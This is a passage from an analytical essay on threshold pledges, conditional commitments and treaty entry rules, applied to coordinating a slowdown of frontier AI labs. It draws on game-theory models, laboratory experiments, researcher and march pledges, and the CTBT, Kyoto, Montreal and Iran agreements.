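Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, extends the idea to repeated rounds, where players can offer different amounts and several kinds of action. Each player now submits two statements. Suppose three labs already delay every training run by two weeks, but all would prefer a delay of four. With only one statement, a lab that asked for four weeks would risk ending the existing arrangement if its rivals still offered two. With two statements, it can say "two weeks if the others delay by four weeks in total" and "four weeks if the others delay by eight in total".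 If its rivals offer only two weeks each, the old arrangement continues.

After each round, the mechanism resets everybody's statements to match the result and reveals nothing else. Oechssler proves that players who choose statements that can't leave them worse off will eventually reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, even if they know nothing about each other's preferences. He marks the paper "very preliminary". The proof assumes that players treat the reset statements as a forecast of what the others will do next, and that they have enough rounds to learn. He has annual climate conferences in mind, but AI labs might have only a few rounds before a lead becomes decisive.

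*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (*Games*, 2025) replaces the two statements with a schedule. Each player states how much it will do for every combination of contributions by the others, and it can't promise less when the others do more. The system then selects the highest contributions that fit all the schedules. A regulator could run this domestically, like a stock exchange, while countries could write their schedules into national law.

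Any outcome that leaves every player at least as well off as no agreement can be stable, including no cooperation at all. The results are better if groups of players can revise their schedules together. Then the only stable outcomes are those in the "core", where no group could make all its members better off by acting alone. In 100 simulations of three countries revising their climate laws over 30 years, nearly all ended close to the core. But the outcome with the greatest total welfare was outside the core, so some group would have had a reason to break away from it.

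In another example from the same paper, relevant to antitrust law, three companies use conditional commitments to reduce their output. The reduction is a "public" good among the companies because it raises the price they can all charge. The mathematics is the same for a safety pact and a cartel, so even a well-designed threshold contract would not resolve critics' suspicion that pacing is a cartel.

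The paper's real-world example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. US states that join promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president, but only once members hold a majority of all electoral votes. Maryland signed first, in 2007, and the compact still hadn't reached that majority in 2025. Waiting hasn't hurt the early members, but the compact hasn't changed how the country elects presidents.

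### Do people sign, and does it help?

Gürdal and colleagues tested an agreement that required unanimous consent with 96 undergraduates at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 2018. Groups of four played ten rounds, each with the same 20 points and payoffs as in the Zurich experiment. Students decided whether to consent to the agreement and chose what to contribute if it failed. If all four consented, the software made each student contribute 20 points in half of the groups and ten in the other half.

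| | Agreement to give 20 points | Agreement to give 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Students consenting in the first round | About 80% | About 80% |
| Groups that agreed in more than half of the rounds | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Share of points contributed | At least 75% from the third round | Always below 50% |
| Earnings per round with an agreement | 32 | 26 |
| Average earnings without one | 21.8 | 23.7 |

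The more demanding agreement got more support, presumably because it was worth more. Some students who rejected the ten-point agreement offered to contribute more than ten points anyway, apparently to show that they wanted a better deal. If labs think the same way, weakening a scheme to attract signatures could reduce the number of labs that sign.

Over time, more students also made the safest choice, which was to consent but contribute nothing if the agreement failed. In the 20-point groups, about a fifth did this at first and more than half did by the tenth round. A generous fallback contribution weakens a threshold pledge. If the other three students would each put in more than ten points anyway, the fourth earns more by refusing and giving nothing than by consenting. Labs face a similar conflict between pledging and leading by example, because the more a lab promises to do alone, the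 less its rivals lose by refusing to sign.

The experiment had no groups without an agreement, so it can't show how much the agreement itself added. Reischmann and Oechssler's earlier experiment did make that comparison, and found higher contributions when players could make conditional statements than in the ordinary voluntary game. Most of their results fitted the prediction that groups would reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. According to Oechssler, later work by Casari and colleagues got similar mechanisms to work in groups of up to 15.

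He also co-organised a small test outside the laboratory, a fundraiser for Ukraine called "Your contribution squared". A participant might promise €20 if at least 20 people promised €20 or more. The fundraiser collected more than €60,000, which shows that strangers will use such conditions with their own money, although nobody knows how much an ordinary appeal would have raised.

All the laboratory results depend on software that carries out the promises. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, tested what happens without such software. Their experiment imitated the Paris climate agreement, in which countries are supposed to increase their commitments over time. It covered 464 participants in 116 groups of four, and about half of the data came from an earlier study with the same rules.

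In most groups, a member's contributions could never go down within a five-round phase. This "ratchet" made people cautious, because a generous start would commit them to high contributions later. In some groups, each member also proposed a minimum before the phase began, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for all. A high proposal was therefore as safe as signing a unanimous contract, since nobody had to give more than the least ambitious member had proposed. The minimum was binding in 22 of these groups, while the other 18 could ignore it.

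The researchers measured cooperation on a scale from 0% (what a selfish player would give) to 100% (what would be best for the group).

| Rules | All five phases | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet alone | 24.5% | 34.7% | 19.1% |
| Ratchet and a non-binding minimum | About 34% | 48.6% | About 30% |
| Ratchet and a binding minimum | 49.3% | 41.9% | 54.8% |

The binding minimum doubled cooperation. The non-binding minimum did not improve it by a statistically significant amount overall, but with only 18 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The difference between the binding and non-binding versions was also only marginally significant over the whole experiment.

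In the first phase, groups with a non-binding minimum did best. Then some members gave less than the agreed minimum, and members who had started out cooperating cut their contributions in response. Someone who saw only the first phase would have concluded that enforcement was unnecessary. The early months of a voluntary AI agreement could be misleading in the same way.

### Pledges by researchers and protesters

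Individuals can also make threshold pledges without their employers' consent. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed one for staff at frontier labs. Each signer would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed. The proposal left K and N open and provisionally listed the labs as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

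A signer could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Organisers would check that each person worked at a frontier lab but keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. A public website would show how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the labs, so that signers could see when the threshold was close and make plans. The first step would be a survey to find out whether enough researchers would accept any version of the pledge.

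The secrecy keeps researchers from annoying their employers by signing a pledge that never takes effect. But the proposal has no reliable way to confirm where someone works without some risk of alerting the employer. Signers also couldn't judge whether the others were likely to follow through.

Requiring N signers at every lab protects each group of employees from stopping while a rival's staff carry on, but it also lets the staff of any one lab block the pledge by not signing. If each of the seven labs had a 70% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, there would be about an 8% chance that all seven would reach it. The two Chinese labs look especially difficult, because their researchers could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. Leaving them out would improve the odds, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign.

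The person who wrote the proposal couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. By September there was plenty of interest in collective action, but much of it took other forms. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that employees at several labs were urging executives to pause, and that some joked about losing count of the open letters they had signed. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wanted to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage".

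The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made no promises about their own work. One signatory, Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. A letter can establish that knowledge, but a conditional pledge would also show how many people were prepared to risk their jobs.

According to the researcher's proposal, even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that society can't rely on the industry to regulate itself. But opponents of regulation could cite the same low number of signatures as proof that researchers aren't very worried. Neither side could safely draw its conclusion from that number alone, as Granovetter's riot example showed.

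The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is collecting conditional pledges to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 had asked for updates.

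The threshold exists because the organisers think a large march would be powerful but a small one could send the wrong message. In *Conditional kickstarter for the Don't Build It march*, the page's designer asked readers to help raise the total from 711 signatures to more than 1,000, when he expected visitors to start believing the march might happen. The campaign passed 1,000, but no rush of signatures had followed by the end of May.

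Some readers suggested starting with 10,000 people, or with smaller marches in several cities. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would take a similar amount of work and require favours from famous supporters, which he didn't want to ask for twice. Another reader said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000. A high threshold can attract people as well as discourage them, because it changes what they are signing up for.

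### The day after the last signature

Reaching a pledge's threshold creates an obligation but does not enforce it. If nothing enforces the three-lab contract, the labs face the original game again once all three have signed. An assurance lab again needs to think each rival is about 82% likely to join, and a free rider again prefers a payoff of 5 to one of 3. The signatures don't show which kind of lab is which, because both kinds had a reason to sign.

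A penalty for breaking the contract changes this, but it must exceed 4 to make joining the better choice whatever a signatory expects the others to do. A penalty of just over 2 would keep a free rider in a full scheme, but a signatory that expects a rival to break the contract would accept even a penalty of 3 rather than join and lose 4.

Oechssler explicitly assumes that each player can bind itself, for example through national law, refundable deposits or contracts. AI labs would have trouble using contracts that restrict output, because courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law. A lab that wanted to leave a joint pause might be able to argue that the pause had been illegal from the start. Employees who agree among themselves to stop work may be in a better legal position, since US antitrust law largely exempts organised labour, though it is less clear that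 the exemption would cover a stoppage over AI safety.

Irving raised the problem that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. A threshold helps with this because anyone can count signatures. But once the pledge takes effect, each lab has to judge whether the others have really slowed down, and that evidence is ambiguous too. A lab can also do less than it promised without openly breaking its word, much as OpenAI's first agreements with evaluators gave them less than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised.

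Individual pledges are even harder to enforce. The researchers' proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, which seems fair but could make the total fall just as it approached the threshold. Someone who signed as a gesture would have to reconsider once a stoppage became likely. Researchers on H-1B work visas would have particular reason to reconsider, because they have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. The designer of the march page expects many signers to mean only that they are likely to come. One reader pointed out that even with a month's notice, fewer than half of all possible dates would suit.

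Large groups can allow for broken promises by collecting more pledges than they need. If two-thirds of the people who pledge actually march, 150,000 pledges will produce a crowd of 100,000. The three labs have no such margin, because if one breaks its promise, the other two each lose 4.

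## What do treaties with entry thresholds show?

Governments have used threshold pledges for decades. Most treaties with many parties contain a minimum participation rule, a clause that delays entry into force until enough states, or particular states, have ratified. A government usually signs a treaty first and ratifies it later, often after its legislature has approved it. Diallo points out in a study of these clauses that until the treaty enters into force, it doesn't bind even the states that have ratified it.

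Some treaties take effect once a set number of states ratify them. The International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications (Kohnz 2006, *Ratification quotas in international agreements*). Other treaties require ratification by the states that matter most. The 1946 whaling convention needed six ratifications, including those of the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Climate treaties have also required members to account for a minimum share of emissions.

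### Why would a free rider vote for a threshold?

In the three-lab example, a scheme with one member missing is useless. Pollution treaties are more forgiving, since each country that cuts its emissions does some good. Kohnz models this with N countries that each decide whether to emit. A country's own emissions bring it a benefit θ but do 1 unit of harm to every country, including itself. Its payoff is therefore

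uᵢ = θᵢeᵢ − (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N),

where e is 1 for a country that emits and 0 for one that doesn't. If θ is between 1 and N for every country, they all emit, although they would all be better off if none did.

With ten countries and θ = 3, a country that stops emitting alone gives up 3 units of benefit and avoids 1 unit of harm, so it loses 2. If k countries stop together, each of them gains k − 3 compared with no treaty, and each outsider gains k.

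| Countries in the treaty | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | No outsiders |

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has shown that such a treaty may stay small. In his model, which Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarises, countries first decide whether to join, then the members decide together whether to act. With these numbers, only four countries join. If there were only three members, they would gain nothing by acting, and a fifth country would get 2 by joining but 4 by staying out.

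A higher threshold makes more countries indispensable. If the treaty needs eight members and seven have ratified, the eighth country gets a payoff of 5 by ratifying and 0 by refusing.

It is less obvious why a country that hopes to free-ride would agree to such a threshold. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, analysed a game in which states choose the threshold, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they decide how much to do. They choose the threshold by anticipating who will sign under it. The paper shows that they can settle on a threshold that produces a sizeable but incomplete coalition, and explains why all of them often accept such a rule even when some don't intend to sign.

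In the table, a country that expects to stay out gets 8 if the treaty needs eight members but only 4 if it needs four, so it wants the others to commit to a large coalition. It would most like a threshold of nine, which leaves it as the only outsider. A country that has no idea who will end up outside prefers a threshold of ten, because it gets 7 with that threshold and an average of 6.3 with nine. A government that argues for a high threshold may therefore be planning either to join or to stay out while everyone else joins.

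### When some countries will never join

If every country has to ratify, nobody can free-ride. With a lower threshold Q, a country has to guess whether the treaty needs it. In Kohnz's model, it ratifies if

(chance that it is decisive) × (Q − θ) > (chance that enough others ratify anyway) × (θ − 1).

With ten countries, θ = 3 and a threshold of eight, a country gains 5 by ratifying if exactly seven others do, and loses 2 if eight or nine others do. It should ratify if the first case is at least 40% as likely as the second. With a threshold of ten, the treaty can't take effect unless every country ratifies, so ratifying can't lead to that loss.

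This seems to favour unanimity, and Kohnz finds that unanimity is best when every country prefers a world without emissions to one in which everybody emits. But suppose two of the ten countries have a θ of 12. Even a treaty with all ten members would leave each of them 2 worse off, so they will never ratify, and a treaty that requires unanimity will never take effect.

Kohnz finds that if negotiators can't tell in advance how many such countries there will be, they should choose the lowest threshold at which the willing countries still ratify. A lower threshold makes the treaty more likely to take effect. But if it is too low, each willing country expects the others to reach it without its help, and some stay out.

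These calculations assume that countries decide simultaneously. In practice, they ratify publicly and one at a time. This can make cooperation harder when some countries will never join, because a willing country can stay out if it sees that the others will reach the threshold without it. But seeing earlier decisions helped the assurance labs, because each lab's membership was essential.

In experiments where players voted on a threshold, groups cooperated well when everyone was needed. When a smaller group would have been enough, players often deliberately blocked agreements that would have left them better off, possibly because they resented free riders.

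### Four agreements compared

The first three agreements in the table have entry thresholds in the usual sense. The Iran deal had only a few named parties and is more useful as an example of how to order the steps after the parties agree.

| Agreement | What it needed to take effect | Who could block it | Reward for taking part | Cost of staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | The largest consumers, acting together | Trade with members and, from 1990, aid | Loss of trade in the chemicals | In force since 1989; ozone-depleting chemicals largely phased out |
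| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Any one of the 44 | Monitoring data, even before entry into force | Mainly criticism | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including enough industrialised ones to cover 55% of that group's emissions | Russia, once the United States had refused | Tradable emission allowances | Mainly criticism | In force from 2005; no measurable effect on emissions |
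| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Verified steps by Iran, then sanctions relief | Iran, or the powers holding the sanctions | Sanctions relief for Iran; limits on its nuclear work for the others | Continued sanctions for Iran | Carried out from 2016; the United States left in 2018 |

### A test ban with 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996 but can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, and the list was meant to cover every state that might plausibly build a bomb. India objected to this condition, which it saw as an attempt to pressure it, and refused to sign.

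Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, which Bower (2008) says is widely considered the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

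Because any of 44 states can block the treaty, even states that would probably ratify under other circumstances have little reason to make the effort. Ratification by China or the United States alone wouldn't bring the treaty into force, and each missing state can point to eight others that haven't ratified. The states that have ratified hold conferences to encourage the rest, but they can't lower the threshold.

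The treaty's signatories started building its verification system without waiting for it to enter into force. In 1996 they set up a preparatory commission, which has built most of a planned network of 337 facilities that monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. AI companies say they need this kind of verification tool before they can slow down, and the signatories built one under a treaty that still isn't in force.

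It is harder to say whether the treaty has prevented any tests. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion, but the United States and Russia had both stopped testing before the treaty existed. Also, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, an important tool, until the treaty is in force.

### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This looked safer than requiring specific named countries to ratify, since no single country could block it.

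But the United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions, and in 2001 President George W. Bush announced that it would not ratify. Russia accounted for another 17%. Without both countries, the remaining industrialised countries could reach only about 47%, which was below the threshold. The rule therefore gave Russia a veto, although it did not name any country.

Russia used its leverage over the Kyoto Protocol, even though the protocol suited it well. Russia's emissions had collapsed along with its economy after 1990, so it could meet its target without cutting emissions and sell the spare allowances. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, from 17 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed on terms for supporting Russia's membership in the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised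 to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after the negotiations ended.

Kyoto thus ended its stalemate but did little to reduce emissions. The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares the emissions of participating countries with those of a weighted mix of non-participants that had previously followed a similar path. It finds no statistically distinguishable effect for Kyoto or for the 2015 Paris Agreement. This doesn't prove that the treaties had no effect, but a large effect should have been visible.

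The paper's explanation is that climate treaties depend on "collective reciprocity". If one country defects, the others can respond only by cutting their own emissions less, which hurts everyone, including the countries that kept their promises. Trade agreements allow "club reciprocity", in which members can withdraw market access from the defector alone. The three labs have only collective reciprocity. If one lab cheats and the other two retaliate by leaving, the scheme ends.

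A treaty's entry threshold can be met too late, as happened with the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol. The 2012 amendment set targets for the years up to 2020, but needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties. It reached that number in October 2020 and entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period it covered.

### Why a trade ban worked for Montreal

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. To enter into force, it needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. It did so in January 1989, less than 16 months after negotiations ended.

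Its members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This reduced "leakage", in which production moves to countries that haven't joined. The restrictions also changed the incentive to free-ride. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense.

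Barrett's model gives the tipping point. Let g be what two countries each gain by trading with each other, z the number of other countries that have joined, and c the net cost of joining before counting trade. A country that joins pays c and loses trade with the N − z − 1 countries still outside. If it stays out, it loses trade with the z members. Joining is better when gz > c + g(N − z − 1), or

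z > (N − 1)/2 + c/(2g).

In the ten-country example, c is 2, because a country gives up a benefit of 3 and avoids 1 unit of harm. If g is 1, joining becomes worthwhile once six other countries have joined, so the ban has turned the free-rider game into an assurance game.

A minimum participation rule complements the trade ban by getting the treaty past its tipping point. If the treaty and the ban take effect only when seven countries have ratified, no country loses by ratifying early. The other three will then want to join because of the ban. Without it, they would stay out and still enjoy the treaty's benefits.

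But the ban has to hurt enough to work. If g were only 0.2, the formula would require more than nine other members, and there are only nine other countries. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) also warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, presumably because they hurt the countries that impose them too. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) adds that linking trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game, in which countries that doubt each other can still fail to cooperate.

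Trade pressure alone might not have been enough to make large developing countries join, because they could have supplied their own markets. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. They planned to spend $160 million over the first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had asked for financial help, so the money may have persuaded them, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

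*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes how 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and CFCs were phased out worldwide by 2010. Because CFCs also warm the planet, the treaty reduced greenhouse gas emissions too. Barrett (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, cites an estimate that this reduction was four to five times as large as the one the Kyoto Protocol was meant to achieve but did not. In his view, the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, so negotiators should look for ways to turn enforcement problems into coordination problems.

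Montreal was also an unusually easy case. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) is subtitled "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them expected to sell the replacements.

The protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment is a better test of the design. It restricts hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* finds that participation was similar to that in Paris but that members' emissions of these gases fell sharply, and attributes the fall to club reciprocity. Kigali's own ban on trade with non-members doesn't begin until 2033, however, so it could explain the fall only if companies and governments were already preparing for it. Money from the Multilateral Fund and the availability of substitutes could also explain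 part of the fall.

### The Iran deal, and the attempt to restart it

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Neither side wanted to act first, because Iran feared dismantling equipment and getting nothing, and the United States feared that Iran would keep its equipment after sanctions were lifted.

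The negotiators solved this with a timetable of verified milestones. Iran first removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and disabled the core of its reactor at Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, confirmed the work on 16 January 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day.

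Iran therefore acted first, but it knew exactly what would follow and who would decide whether it had done enough. Western governments were protected too, because if a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and Russia couldn't use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

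The protection was one-sided, because the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits in stages.

When Joe Biden became president in January 2021, both governments said they wanted to restore the deal. The United States said it would return once Iran complied again, and Iran said it would comply once the United States lifted sanctions, so each waited for the other to act first. Talks on the order of steps began in Vienna that April and came close to an agreement in 2022, but never produced one.

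The order of steps was not the only obstacle. Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president wouldn't leave the deal again, which Biden had no power to give. The two sides also disagreed about an inspection into undeclared nuclear material, and Iran had gained knowledge about centrifuges that no agreement could take back. In 2015 each side had doubted the other's intentions, but by 2021 Iran had seen the United States leave. In September 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions.

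### Names, numbers and early work

A treaty can name the states it needs and still enter into force quickly. The whaling convention named five and entered into force within two years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain plus 40 other states, and also took less than two years. The states named in these two treaties all wanted the agreement, while several of those named in the test ban did not.

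If a treaty doesn't name the states that must ratify it, it can enter into force without the most important ones. The International Criminal Court reached its 60 ratifications in 2002, but the United States, Russia and China are not members. That is tolerable for a court that can still try people from other countries, but a pause in AI development without the United States and China would leave much of that development running. Setting the threshold as a share of emissions or consumption is a sensible compromise, though under the Kyoto Protocol one state's departure left another with a large enough share to block entry into force.

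The Montreal Protocol rewarded members and penalized non-members. Kyoto offered Russia large benefits for joining but contained nothing that would make the United States regret refusing. The test ban gives signatories useful data but few other benefits that they couldn't get just by not testing. In the ten-country model, a threshold can make the decisive country join, but a country that isn't needed to reach the threshold will join only to gain a reward or avoid a penalty.

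Negotiators can also reduce the damage from a missed threshold by having states apply parts of a treaty before it enters into force. The test ban's signatories did this with monitoring. Governments went further with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which they applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it. The agreement needed acceptance by countries with 85% of its members' trade and never formally reached that level, but it became one of the most successful agreements of the century. Provisional application makes delay less harmful, but it also reduces the pressure to ratify, since states already have much of what they wanted.

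### Did the thresholds make the difference?

A serious weakness of these comparisons is that negotiators choose the rules. They may pick thresholds they already expect to meet, so a quick entry into force may reflect their forecast more than the effect of the rule. They may also require ratification by a long list of named states where distrust is greatest. The test ban might have struggled to enter into force under any rule that could have satisfied the nuclear powers.

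Paris and Kyoto both needed 55 countries and 55% of emissions to enter into force, although Paris counted the emissions of all countries and Kyoto only those of industrialised ones. Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force, while Paris took less than 11 months. The main reason was surely that countries set their own targets under Paris and the targets aren't binding.

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that minimum participation rules help states ratify by reducing their uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. This is what we would expect from the three-lab contract. But even if such a rule speeds up ratification, the treaty may change nothing, as happened with Kyoto.

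Research on other parts of treaty design gives mixed results. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, which covers more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950, finds that precise obligations barely reduce the number of ratifications and that monitoring and enforcement have no significant effect. It finds more support for the idea that offers of assistance encourage states to join, which fits the history of the Multilateral Fund. Spilker and Koubi's *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty*, which covers a similar body of treaties, finds that demanding treaties do deter ratification, as do national rules that require a supermajority, such as the US Senate's two-thirds rule. The disagreement matters for AI because governments might weaken a treaty to attract members who would have joined a stronger one.

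Researchers who study treaties' results instead of their ratification are more pessimistic. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* combines the results of 224 quantitative evaluations, which its lead author's team found by searching 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders. The main exceptions were trade and financial treaties, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Selection affects this finding too, because governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already intended to comply.

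An entry threshold also doesn't keep members in. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026 (*How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*), and the agreement stayed in force without it. Barrett (1998) argues that the real limit on international cooperation is the difficulty of deterring free riders, not of enforcing compliance. Governments can usually withdraw legally from a treaty they no longer want to comply with, so punishing violations achieves little unless the treaty also makes withdrawal unattractive.

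### What changes when the subject is AI?

Most of these treaties needed dozens of countries. An agreement to slow frontier AI might need only the United States and China, plus a few countries that make chips or host large data centres. A minimum participation rule adds almost nothing to a treaty between two states, because either can block it by refusing to join, whatever the text says. Diallo notes that a bilateral treaty by default takes effect when the second state signs. If Chan is right that Beijing sees little danger, China resembles the countries in Kohnz's model that will never ratify, and no threshold would help.

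Montreal's trade ban is also harder to copy when few countries are involved. Under Montreal, the pressure on outsiders grew as more countries joined. With only two countries, pressure can't build up this way, and the formula reduces to g > c, meaning each country would have to lose more by being cut off from the other than by slowing down. The United States already withholds its most advanced chips from China, so threatening to do so would add little pressure, but offering to relax the controls could be a substantial reward.

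A ban might work better on third countries. If the United States and China had agreed, a country that wanted to host an unrestricted lab would have trouble getting chips, and companies would have less reason to move there. A threshold could then be useful. Like Montreal's rule on consumption, it could bring the agreement into effect once members controlled a large share of the total, for example 90% of the world's advanced AI chips.

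The measure would need frequent updating. The test ban treaty still uses a list of states drawn up in 1996, and Kyoto gave Russia allowances based on an economy that no longer existed when Russia ratified. A list of frontier AI companies could be out of date within a year. Basing limits on the computing power each company has on some future date would be worse, because it would reward companies for building as fast as possible until then. Using a past date would avoid that, but would favour the companies that were ahead at the time.

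Delay is also more dangerous for an AI agreement. CFCs accumulated slowly, so 16 months made little difference to the ozone layer, but 16 months is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China in AI. An AI agreement would probably have to take effect provisionally when signed, with evaluations and chip monitoring starting then and limits on development following once enough members had joined.

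Governments would also be making promises about the conduct of private companies. Treaties have done this before, since private companies made most CFCs. But those companies could sell substitutes, while a company that stops training larger models has no obvious replacement to offer its customers. Companies could instead write a threshold pact among themselves, which wouldn't need ratification but would raise antitrust problems that a treaty backed by national law would largely remove.

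In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and the test ban fell well short. Barack Obama avoided that vote by treating the Iran deal as a political commitment, which let it take effect within six months but also let his successor leave simply by announcing it. If an AI agreement took the same form, China would have to decide how much to give up for an American promise that might last only until the next election.

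## Which guarantees make it safe to join, and who can give them?

An entry threshold protects a member only until the scheme begins. To join safely, a member also needs a guarantee, an arrangement that limits its losses if others don't join or later cheat.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states cooperate more readily if they lose less by trusting the wrong partner, gain less by cheating, or have more confidence in each other. In the three-lab example, these correspond to the loss of 4 from joining without both rivals, the 5 that a free rider gets by staying out, and the probability that the rivals will join. A guarantee that changes one of these numbers may leave the others unchanged.

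### Insurance that may never pay out

An indemnity is a promise to compensate someone for a particular loss. Suppose a government promises labs A and B 4.1 each if they join and at least one rival stays out. In the assurance version, A then gets 0.1 by joining when a rival stays out, compared with 0 for staying out. If both rivals join, A gets 3 by joining, compared with 1 for staying out. Joining is therefore A's best choice whatever the others do, and the same is true of B. C has no indemnity, but it can see that A and B will join, so it joins too, and the government pays nothing because no lab stayed out.

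An unconditional subsidy with the same effect would cost more than 8, because A and B would each need more than 4 and would collect it even if everyone joined. With the indemnity, the guarantor risks a similar sum but pays only if C acts against its own interests. Insuring A alone wouldn't be enough, because B and C would each still need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would join. The indemnity has to be much larger than Tabarrok's payment to the signers of a failed contract, because those signers don't have to join once the contract fails.

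Economists have found that unequal treatment is often the cheapest way to start a joint project, even if it may seem unfair to insure two identical labs and not the third. Ilya Segal's *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003) studies an organiser who makes offers to several people whose decisions affect one another. To make sure they don't all refuse, the organiser can offer some of them terms worth accepting even if the rest refuse, then offer the rest less. Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) reaches a similar result for teams of identical workers. If each worker's effort makes the others' effort more valuable, the cheapest pay scheme that reliably gets everyone to work pays them different amounts.

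The free-rider version is harder to insure. A and B would join, but C would stay out and collect 5. The government would have to pay 8.2 because of C's free riding, so it would need to combine the indemnity with a penalty of more than 2 on C.

The labs also have to believe the insurer will pay. If A thinks payment is 80% likely, the promised payment must be more than 5 to cover an expected loss of 4. A charity could hardly insure a lab's position at the frontier. A national government might be able to, perhaps with computing power or contracts instead of cash, but a later legislature could cancel the promise. Nobody could credibly insure the United States or China against losing the lead in AI.

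The labs could insure each other. Suppose each deposits 8.2 with a trustee, who returns the deposits if any of the three fails to pay. If all three pay but C stays out of the scheme, C forfeits its deposit, and A and B receive 4.1 each. This works even among free riders, because C gets 3 by joining, which is more than the 5 minus 8.2 it gets by staying out. But a deposit that enforces a joint slowdown could breach antitrust law, and someone has to decide whether C has stayed out.

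### How good does monitoring have to be?

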